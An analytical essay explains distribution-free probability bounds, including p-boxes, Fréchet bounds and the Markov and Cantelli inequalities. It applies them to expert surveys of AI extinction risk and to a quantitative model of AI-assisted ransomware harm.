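If the minimum, maximum and mean are right, the true distribution certainly lies inside the box. A box built from a sample has a weaker guarantee. The best-known example, Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits, is a band of fixed width around the sample's cumulative distribution. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a 95% confidence band contains the whole true distribution in 95% of samples.

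With 15 observations, the band extends 34 percentage points above and below the sample's curve. The lower curve therefore stops at 66% after the largest observation, and up to 34% of the probability could lie beyond it. In an example with 15 measurements, the largest about 38, Ferson and colleagues find that the true mean could be as high as 30.3 even if no value can exceed the sample's largest. This limit rises linearly with the assumed maximum, reaching about 85 for a maximum of 200. That figure depends much more on the analyst's choice of maximum than on the data.

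Saw and colleagues derived a version of Chebyshev's inequality for means and variances estimated from samples. Its upper bound on the probability never falls below a level that depends on the sample size, however high the threshold.

The difference between certain and statistical bounds grows when an analyst combines p-boxes. The rules of p-box arithmetic guarantee a valid result only if every input box contains its true distribution. If a model has ten inputs with 95% bands from ten independent samples, all ten bands contain their true distributions only about 60% of the time. Ferson and colleagues wrote that there was still no theory to justify calculating with such bands, and that the results depend on assuming that the bands contain the true distributions.

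### Arithmetic with boxes

To combine two boxes, an analyst cuts each one into horizontal slices. Each slice has a known probability, its height, and covers an interval of possible values, its width. (A list of intervals with probabilities is called a Dempster–Shafer structure.) The analyst then pairs every slice of one box with every slice of the other and works out the lowest and highest result for each pair. Finally, the analyst assigns a probability to each pair, or cell.

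For example, suppose an analyst thinks that the chance of some incident next year is between 0 and 50%, with a median of 10%, and that the loss if it happens is between $1 million and $100 million, with a median of $10 million. Each box has two slices, with a probability of 50% each. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives the expected annual loss in each of the four cells:

| | Loss of $1–10 million | Loss of $10–100 million |
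|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0–10% | $0–1 million | $0–10 million |
| Chance of 10–50% | $0.1–5 million | $1–50 million |

Only the bottom-right cell includes expected losses above $10 million, so the probability of such a loss is at most the probability of that cell. If the chance and the loss are independent, each cell has a probability of 50% × 50%, which makes the upper bound 25%. The lower bound is zero, because no cell lies entirely above $10 million.

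An analyst who thinks that high chances go with high losses can represent this with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The Gaussian copula, which uses the normal distribution's pattern of dependence, gives the bottom-right cell a probability of 33% if its correlation is 0.5.

If the analyst instead knows nothing about the dependence, the four cell probabilities are unknown, but none can be negative, and each row and column must still add up to 50%. Maximising the probability of the bottom-right cell under these constraints is a linear programme. The maximum is 50%, reached when high chances always go with high losses.

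The method is the same for larger problems. Ferson and colleagues cut each box into 100 slices, so the sum of two quantities has 10,000 cells, each with a probability of 0.0001 if the quantities are independent. Finer slices follow curved boxes more closely, and rounding the ends of each interval outward keeps the result valid.

### Iskandar's inspection model

Iskandar applies all three treatments of dependence to a model of livestock imports in which an inspector tests ten animals from a herd. If a diseased herd passes, an outbreak follows, and if a test detects disease, the herd is destroyed. The infection probability and the outbreak cost have the boxes described above. The other two uncertain inputs are the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it detects a diseased animal, and its specificity, which is the chance that it clears a healthy one. Both have fully specified distributions,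 with means of 0.85 and 0.90 respectively.

With 20 slices for each input, there are 160,000 cells. Iskandar evaluates the loss at the 16 corners of each cell to find its lowest and highest value, and then computes limits on the expected loss under eleven combinations of assumptions. Four of them are:

| Assumption about dependence | Median expected loss (millions) | Chance that it exceeds 3 million |
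|---|---|---|
| All four inputs independent | 0.31 to 2.91 | 0 to 47.7% |
| Gaussian copulas within the disease pair and the test pair | 0.31 to 2.88 | 0 to 46.3% |
| Unknown between infection probability and outbreak cost | 0.31 to 3.02 | 0 to 50.2% |
| Unknown between the disease pair and the test pair | 0.31 to 3.08 | 0 to 52.5% |

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affects the tail, and that independence is a substantive assumption that needs justification. The results support the second conclusion better than the first, because dropping independence adds about five percentage points to an upper bound that the wide boxes for infection and cost had already put near 48%. A conventional simulation, with a specific curve for every input, gives a median of about 1.4 million but doesn't show how much of that figure depends on the choice of curves.

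Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between some of the eleven combinations are probably noise. Allowing any dependence between sensitivity and specificity should never lower the ceiling, since independence is one of the cases allowed, yet in one comparison the ceiling falls from 47.7% to 47.5%.

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, point out that dependence usually doesn't matter when combining two quantities if one of them is known only as an interval. Every slice of an interval is the whole interval, so it makes no difference which slice of the other quantity it is paired with. Iskandar's boxes are close to intervals, which is why dependence mattered so little. As the inputs become better known, dependence accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty.

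The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of boxes. With 20 boxes and only five slices each, there are about 95 trillion cells, and the computer has to find the lowest and highest output in each one. Iskandar suggests sampling the cells or replacing the model with a faster approximation, but leaves open how much error either would introduce.

### Events that must all happen

Fault trees, which engineers use to analyse accidents, combine events instead of quantities. An accident may need several events to happen together, or any one of several. Maurice Fréchet found in 1935 how far the probability of such a combination can range when nothing is known about the dependence between the events. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

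max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The probability that all the events happen is at most the probability of the least likely one. The floor on the first line holds because event i fails to happen with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that at least one event fails to happen is at most the sum of these probabilities. All four limits are sharp. For example, two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 both happen with probability 0.0638 if they are independent, 0.22 if the second never happens without the first, and zero if they exclude each other.

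Suppose an accident requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million. If we don't assume independence, it could be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

The high end of that range is plausible. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a shared manufacturing history among the causes that can disable several components at once, and note that in engineering practice such common causes often dominate random hardware failures. If one common cause disables all three safeguards in one use out of 1,000, the chance of a joint failure is at least 0.1%, even though each safeguard fails only 1% of the time. Testing the safeguards separately cannot reveal this, but testing them in pairs would help, because all three cannot fail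 together more often than any two of them do. If two of the safeguards fail together at most once in 10,000 uses, then all three fail together at most that often.

The same problem arises in arguments that a catastrophe needs several steps. If five steps are all necessary and each has a probability of 0.3, the probability that all five happen is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, if they are independent. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.3. The low figure therefore depends mostly on assuming independence, since the five probabilities alone are compatible with a risk more than 100 times higher.

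The range is much narrower when the steps are likely. Five steps with a probability of 0.9 each all happen with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and independence gives 0.59. The range is also narrow when any one of several rare events is enough. With five routes to a disaster, each with a probability of 1%, the probability of disaster is between 1% and 5%, and independence gives 4.9%. Dependence matters most when several unlikely things must coincide. People usually argue that a system with many safeguards is safe because several unlikely failures would have to coincide.

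### Chains of conditional probabilities

Multiplication needs no assumption of independence if each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each of five steps has a probability of 0.3 given that the earlier ones occur, the probability of all five is exactly 0.3^5 = 0.00243, whether or not the steps are independent. The Fréchet bounds apply when each step's probability is assessed separately, without conditioning on the earlier steps. Multiplying those separate probabilities as though they were conditional is an error.

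A different dependence problem remains if the conditional probabilities are themselves uncertain. The probability of the whole chain is then the mean of the product of the factors, because the mean of an uncertain risk is the risk. This can differ from the product of their means. For two factors,

mean of the product = product of the means + correlation × product of the standard deviations

If both factors have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of their product is 0.25 plus their covariance, which is between −0.09 and 0.09, so the mean product is between 0.16 and 0.34. Both extremes are possible, for example when each factor is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the factors are always equal, the mean product is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, and if one is high whenever the other is low, the product is always 0.16. A simulation that draws the two factors independently gives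 0.25, but its output doesn't show that this result depends on assuming independence.

Positive correlation seems more likely than negative when the same unknown, such as how capable a future system will be, affects several steps. The effect of correlation grows with the length of the chain. If five factors are equally likely to be all 0.2 or all 0.8, the mean of their product is 0.164. Multiplying their five means gives 0.031, about a fifth of that.

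Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25, which is too low because the chain rule requires the probability of the second step given that the first has happened. If the first step happens, this is evidence that the factors are high, and the chance that they are 0.8 rises from 50% to 80%. The probability of the second step is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. A forecaster who imagines that the first step has happened, and revises everything else accordingly, doesn't need to correct for correlation. But a team that asks a different expert about each step, and never tells them to update on the earlier ones, will probably get something closer to 0.5 for the second step.

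### Tails of products

The mean of the product is the probability of the chain, but an analyst may also want to know how likely the product is to be high. Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables*, answer this question for n non-negative factors that share a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. One application they consider is the wealth of an investor, which is multiplied by an uncertain factor each month.

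Their ceiling has a simple explanation. The average of several non-negative numbers is never below their geometric mean, the nth root of their product. So if the product is at least γ, the average of the factors is at least c, the nth root of γ. The average has a mean of μ and a variance of s² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and Cantelli's inequality gives

P(product ≥ γ) ≤ s² / (s² + (c − μ)²)

This is the ceiling when c is at least μ + s²/μ. For c between μ and that value, Markov's inequality gives the lower ceiling μ/c, and for smaller c the formula gives no limit.

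Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues prove that the upper bound cannot be lowered if the analyst knows only upper limits on the variances and covariances. For five factors, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability that their product is at least 0.5 is at most 11.6% if the factors are uncorrelated and at most 28% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

For high enough thresholds, the ceiling is sharp even if the variances and correlations are known exactly, but the proof allows factors above 1. In the worst case constructed for the uncorrelated example, one of the five factors is sometimes about 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. The 11.6% ceiling is therefore still valid for a chain of probabilities, but a slightly lower one may be possible.

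The result for low products is more surprising. If the number of factors exceeds

(μ² + σ²) / ((1 − ρ)σ²) + 1

then the means, standard deviations and correlations are compatible with a product that is always zero. For uncorrelated factors with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this number is 4.8, so five factors are enough. In such a distribution one factor is zero in every possible case, though not always the same one. This can happen with probabilities too, if the other four factors range from about 0.38 to 0.87. Each factor still averages 0.5, and every pair is uncorrelated, but the chain can never be completed. Independent factors with the same figures have a mean product of 3.1%. Checking that the factors in a risk model are uncorrelated in pairs is therefore not enough to justify multiplying their means.

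### Repeated variables and lost information

P-box arithmetic can give a result that is much too wide if the same uncertain quantity appears twice in a formula. If an attack succeeds with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.4, the chance that a first attempt succeeds and an independent second one fails is p(1 − p). Interval arithmetic multiplies 0.2–0.4 by 0.6–0.8 and gives 0.12 to 0.32. But the low end combines p = 0.2 with 1 − p = 0.6, which cannot both be true. The correct range is 0.16 to 0.24. Rewriting the formula so that p appears only once, as ¼ − (p − ½)², gives the correct range, but this isn't possible for every model.

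A box that is wider than necessary still contains the true distribution. Ferson and colleagues note that the method for independent inputs can make a worse error and produce a box that excludes it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and a model uses it in two steps, so the result is p². The chance that p² is 0.64 is 50%, but software that treats the two appearances of p as independent gives 25%.

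A box also loses information, because it contains distributions that the original figures rule out. Iskandar's box for the outbreak cost started from a mean of exactly 10 million. But its upper curve, treated as a distribution, has a mean of about 5.9 million, and its lower curve about 15.5 million. If an analyst passes only the two curves to the next stage of a calculation, the expected cost could be anything between those figures. Passing on the mean as well avoids this.

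Ferson and colleagues give a more extreme example. A quantity that lies either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1 has the same box as one that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If an analyst is sure that a dangerous process will either stop early or run nearly to completion, the box does not record this. The full set of distributions compatible with the evidence would, but such sets are often very hard to compute with, and analysts use boxes largely because two curves are easy to store and combine.

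## Expert surveys: bounds tested against the answers people gave

Expert surveys allow a direct check on these ceilings, because organisers sometimes publish both the summary figures and the number of people who gave high answers. The quantity here is the probability each respondent gave, which can't exceed 100%, and each ceiling limits the share of respondents who answered at or above some level.

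### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field of reducing risks of human extinction and similar disasters. In February 2026, attendees gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify a cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the mean was 34.1%, the median 25% and the standard deviation 24.2 percentage points. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

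Nine people, or 15% of the panel, answered 70% or more. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives an upper bound of 34.1/70, or 49%. Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation and lowers the bound to 31%, which is still about twice the actual share. The share would reach 31% only if that many people answered exactly 70% and everyone else answered about 18%. The real answers were more scattered, so much of the standard deviation came from people well below 70%.

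The ceilings do worse for the share of answers above 50%. Markov's inequality gives a ceiling of 68%. Cantelli's gives 70%, because its worst case includes some answers of about −3%. The range excludes such answers, and combining it with the mean and standard deviation gives a sharp bound of 62%. The share could approach 62% only if 38% of the panel answered 5%, 59% answered just over 50%, and 3% answered 95%.

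But the organisers also published the upper quartile, which is 50%, so at most a quarter of the respondents answered more than that.

| Answer | Ceiling from the mean | Ceiling from the mean, standard deviation and range | Ceiling from the upper quartile | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 68% | 62% | 25% | 15–25% |
| 70% or more | 49% | 31% | 25% | 15% |

So one published quartile can give a tighter bound than a mean, a variance and both ends of the range combined. A quartile describes how many people are on each side of a value, which is the quantity we want to bound. The mean and variance hardly change when someone moves from 49% to 51%, so they only loosely constrain how many people are on each side of 50%. The quartile also shows that at least a quarter of the panel answered 50% or more, while the mean, standard deviation and range guarantee only 3%.

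The quartile bound loses its advantage over Cantelli's at thresholds above about 76%. It stays at 25% up to the highest answer, while Cantelli's keeps falling and reaches 16% for answers of 90% or more. Using every published figure at once doesn't improve on 25% at the 70% threshold, because a panel split almost evenly between answers of 8%, 16%, 42% and 70% would fit all of them.

The quartile limits the share of respondents who answered *more than* 50%. That limit doesn't cover answers of exactly 50%, which could be common because people like round numbers. For answers of 50% *or more*, the best bound of the kind in the table comes from the median, which limits the share to half of respondents.

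### What a median leaves open

Many surveys publish only a median. If the median answer is 10%, the mean can be anywhere from 5% to 55%. It is 5% if half the panel answers 0% and half answers 10%, and 55% if half answers 10% and half answers 100%. In general, if the median is m, the mean lies between m/2 and (1 + m)/2.

This matters for the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, first supposing slow AI progress up to 2030 and then supposing rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answers were:

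| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the last two rows, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

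Given only the medians, the mean answer for 2100 could be anywhere from 1% to 51% under slow progress and from 5% to 55% under rapid progress. The medians therefore don't prove that the mean was higher under rapid progress, although the written reasons make it very likely. They also put only a loose limit on the share of experts with extreme views, since up to half the panel could have answered 50% or more in either scenario.

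Medians also don't add or divide like ordinary quantities. Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, a ratio of two-thirds. Rather than dividing the medians, the institute computed AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median, which also came to about two-thirds. The two methods can give very different results, though. Suppose three people put the AI risk at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the total risk at 10%, 11% and 100%. The ratio of the medians is 10/11, or 91%, but the median ratio is 20%.

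Adding the quartiles to the range narrows the bounds on the mean considerably. Each quarter of the answers must lie between two of the five published figures, so the lowest possible mean is the average of the four lowest figures and the highest is the average of the four highest. For the summit survey, these bounds are 23.5% and 46%, and the actual mean was 34.1%.

The same calculation works for an older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The institute had 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), spend months making predictions and trying to persuade each other. On human extinction from AI by 2100, the AI experts' quartiles were 0.25%, 3% and 12%, and the superforecasters' were roughly zero, 0.38% and 1%. The experts' mean must therefore lie between 3.8% and 28.8%, and the superforecasters' between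 about 0.3% and 25.3%. These ranges mostly overlap, even though the groups' medians differ by a factor of eight. Nearly all of the width of these ranges comes from the top quarter of each group, whose answers could be anywhere up to 100%.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* publishes means instead. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm of supposedly similar scale. MIT FutureTech's severity table includes authoritarian lock-in and a total surveillance state.

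The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no extra measures against AI risks. The highest mean probability was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both means fell to about 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" mitigations.

Since the mean answer was 21.5%, Markov's inequality implies that at most 43% of the experts who rated dangerous capabilities answered 50% or more. The study also gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean, 16.9% to 26.4%, which can be used to estimate the standard deviation of the answers. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters per risk varied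 from 34 to 163. If 100 experts rated dangerous capabilities, the standard deviation would be about 24 points, and Cantelli's inequality would lower the ceiling only from 43% to 42%.

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that AI had a one-in-five chance of acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The article wrongly presents the experts' average credence as an actual chance, and it misdescribes an outcome that could be a $100 billion loss with no deaths as one that could kill millions. The study warns that its means summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

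The definition probably explains much of the gap between this study and the panel above, whose median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 even with rapid progress. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people. The Delphi team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testing showed that some AI harms already cost more than that each year.

The study's questions did not cover the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding up the 18 risks does not give it. If one person held all the panel's means as credences, that chance could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100% under the Fréchet bounds.

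### Which question a mean belongs to

The most quoted figures come from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Four different questions concerned something like extinction, and each has its own mean:

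| What the respondent gave a probability for | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

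Each respondent saw one of the first three questions, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also saw the fourth, which included an instruction to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist at some point.

Secondary sources sometimes misreport these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as the mean "extinction risk within 100 years", which has the right time limit but leaves out disempowerment. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports the 5% median as a mean. The second mistake would make a bound too low. A mean of 5% would imply that at most 10% of respondents answered 50% or more, while the actual mean of 16.2% allows up to 32%.

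The standard deviation for the first question, 23 points, barely lowers that 32%. The upper quartile lowers it more, even though the researchers published only the distance between the quartiles, 19 points. The lower quartile must be between zero and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%. At most a quarter of respondents can therefore have answered more than 24%, so at most a quarter can have answered 50% or more.

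The published shares for the fourth question allow another test. By Markov's inequality, at most 90% of respondents could have answered 10% or more, and 38% did. At most 36% could have answered 25% or more, and about one in ten did.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of AI Impacts' newer survey, from 2024, so the 2023 figures record what researchers thought before the rapid progress that followed.

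### People who did not answer

These ceilings are certain for the people who answered, but they apply to others only if the respondents resemble them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used an adapted version of the first question in the table. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band, so at least half the audience chose that band or a higher one. Markov's inequality guarantees that no more than 41% of the AI researchers answered 40% or above, but that limit does not hold for the audience. The audience had chosen to attend, but the gap cannot be attributed to selection alone, because the wording also differed slightly and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

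The summit's respondents were also a heavily selected group. People who find AI risk implausible rarely become leaders of organisations that work on it, and the results leave out attendees who would not share their answers. Some readers complained that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion within the field.

About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey did so. Depending on the version of the extinction question, between 41% and 51% of them gave a probability of 10% or more. Using the lower figure, if all the non-respondents would have answered below 10%, the share among all invited researchers would be 0.15 × 41%, or about 6%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it would be 91%. This is another distribution-free bound, but it is so wide that it is nearly useless, so anyone generalizing to all AI researchers has to argue that the non-respondents were not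 very different from the respondents.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes that argument. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about it gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

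Two researchers who were invited to take the survey criticized it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer requests for work from strangers, and she pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

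AI Impacts' reply is convincing for the median but weaker for the mean, which a small group can shift a long way. Suppose a tenth of respondents took part only because they were worried, and their average answer was 60%. Without them, the mean for the first question would be 11.3% instead of 16.2%, and Markov's ceiling on the share answering 50% or more would fall from 32% to 23%.

Asking more respondents doesn't help if they share the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answer of about 10% lies between the researchers' median and mean, but the models were trained on overlapping text, so their answers are hardly independent.

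### Wording, rounding and overconfidence

The answers in the 2023 table are inconsistent. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave a higher mean, 19.4% against 16.2%, and a median twice as high. The gap of 3.2 points is more than two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine. The ceiling calculated from each mean is valid for that set of answers, but the two sets cannot both express the respondents' considered beliefs.

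Changing the prompt can have a far larger effect. In a study connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median of 5% when asked in the usual way. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, so someone who says 5% may just mean "unlikely".

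AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. A person who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny number. And those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. Still, the prompt experiment shows that a median as low as the experts' 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress depends heavily on whether people can and do answer in fractions of a percent. Rounding to whole percentages would make it 0 or 1%.

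Rounding has little effect on means. If everyone rounds to the nearest 5%, the mean can be off by at most 2.5 points. Rounding can change the share above a threshold by much more, because many people who believe 48% could write 50%.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates of AI doom ranging from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Definitions of doom vary, but if the two mean the same event, one of them has given the actual outcome a probability of 0.1% or less. An inequality can limit how many people are very sure of catastrophe, but it can't show whether their confidence is justified.

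### Whether the answers should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore surveys that collect such probabilities and publish an average. They argue that nobody has grounds for any particular estimate of existential risk from AI, though they don't object in principle to giving a probability to a unique event.

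They say a forecaster can justify a probability from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory, or from a good record of judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events, and there is no theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, where scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. That leaves judgement, but the estimates of well-informed people in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more, and few changed their minds after months of discussion.

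They add that a good track record would not help, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their logarithmic scores which is better.

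That number is so large because the two agree on 99% of the events. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Larger errors are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, an outcome that would have only a 5% chance if the 1% were right. So exaggeration is detectable when there are many comparable rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there are no 300 comparable events for an AI takeover.

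They also list reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and published medians become anchors for later answers. Averaging will not remove a bias that everyone shares, as they argue, but it does remove the error that comes from disagreement. The average squared error of the respondents always equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers. At the summit, the variance was 0.059, with probabilities measured from 0 to 1. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the squared error of the panel's mean will therefore be 0.059 lower than the average squared error of its members, though the mean could still be a bad estimate.

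Grace's main reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on a guess about how harmful it will be. The guesses of many informed people, she argues, are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also thinks the surveys disproved what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She calls the numbers rough estimates that should prompt more careful study.

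A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They had already answered that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That is a defensible view about what governments owe their citizens, but it doesn't make the risk small, and people who would bear the harm without having agreed to it might put the burden of proof elsewhere.

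Another reader pointed out that most survey questions ask for the overall probability of catastrophe, which already includes whatever each respondent expects governments and companies to do. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change that probability, and better-calibrated answers to the same questions would not provide this. Someone may answer 5% because she expects strict regulation, so her answer doesn't imply that regulation is unnecessary. The Delphi study's two scenarios partly separate the risk from the expected policy response, but the description of "pragmatic" mitigations was so brief that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

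## Risk models that report expected harm

A quantitative risk model calculates an overall estimate from smaller judgements, such as how many criminal groups carry out a certain attack and how often each step succeeds, whereas a survey respondent gives the probability of a catastrophe in a single answer. The model's result is usually an expected harm, such as an average loss in dollars per year. This is the input that Markov's inequality requires, provided that it is a true mean and covers every route to the loss.

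### Building the model

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators published a method for such models and an application of it to cybercrime. The method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treats the harm from one scenario as a product:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

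A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a route of attack. SaferAI's example categories allow 560 combinations, and the cybercrime application uses nine of them. The modellers first estimate each factor, mostly from crime statistics and case studies, for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then, in a modified Delphi study, they ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder.

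Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The products form a distribution for the expected annual harm. Using one expert at a time preserves some of the dependence between factors, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

### One scenario in numbers

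The example that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives in most detail is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Groups of about ten criminals break in through unpatched software, copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. These are the estimates without AI, where "low" and "high" are the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
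|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
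| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the ransom paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year, of which 1.9%, or about 38, end in a payment. The criminals aim for an average ransom of about $100,000, so they would collect $3.8 million a year. The victims' other costs would add to that. If every factor took its low value, there would be about one payment every 80 years, and if every factor took its high value, there would be about 4,300 a year. The simulation rarely produces anything near these extremes, because nearly all the factors would have to be extreme in the same direction.

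The product of the most likely values is not the mean, and the paper warns against multiplying them. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is the minimum, plus four times the most likely value, plus the maximum, all divided by six. If the number of groups had a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, its mean would be 13.5. The same calculation for attempts per group gives 229. Multiplying the two means gives about 3,100 attempts a year, about 50% more than multiplying the most likely values.

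Several of the inputs are rough. The modellers arrive at ten groups by starting from 200 of the right size and assuming that 40% attack firms like these, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% get in through software flaws. The second 40% comes from statistics on ransomware in general, and the 29% from attacks on firms of about this size. Multiplying these two percentages assumes that the two habits are unrelated. Without that assumption, the number of groups could be from 0 to 23, which is 29% of the 80 groups that attack such firms. The modellers get one estimate of attempts per group, 350 a year, by dividing about 35 known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. But the most likely values for the technical steps multiply to 6.4%, which would raise the estimate to about 550, more than the model's 95th percentile.

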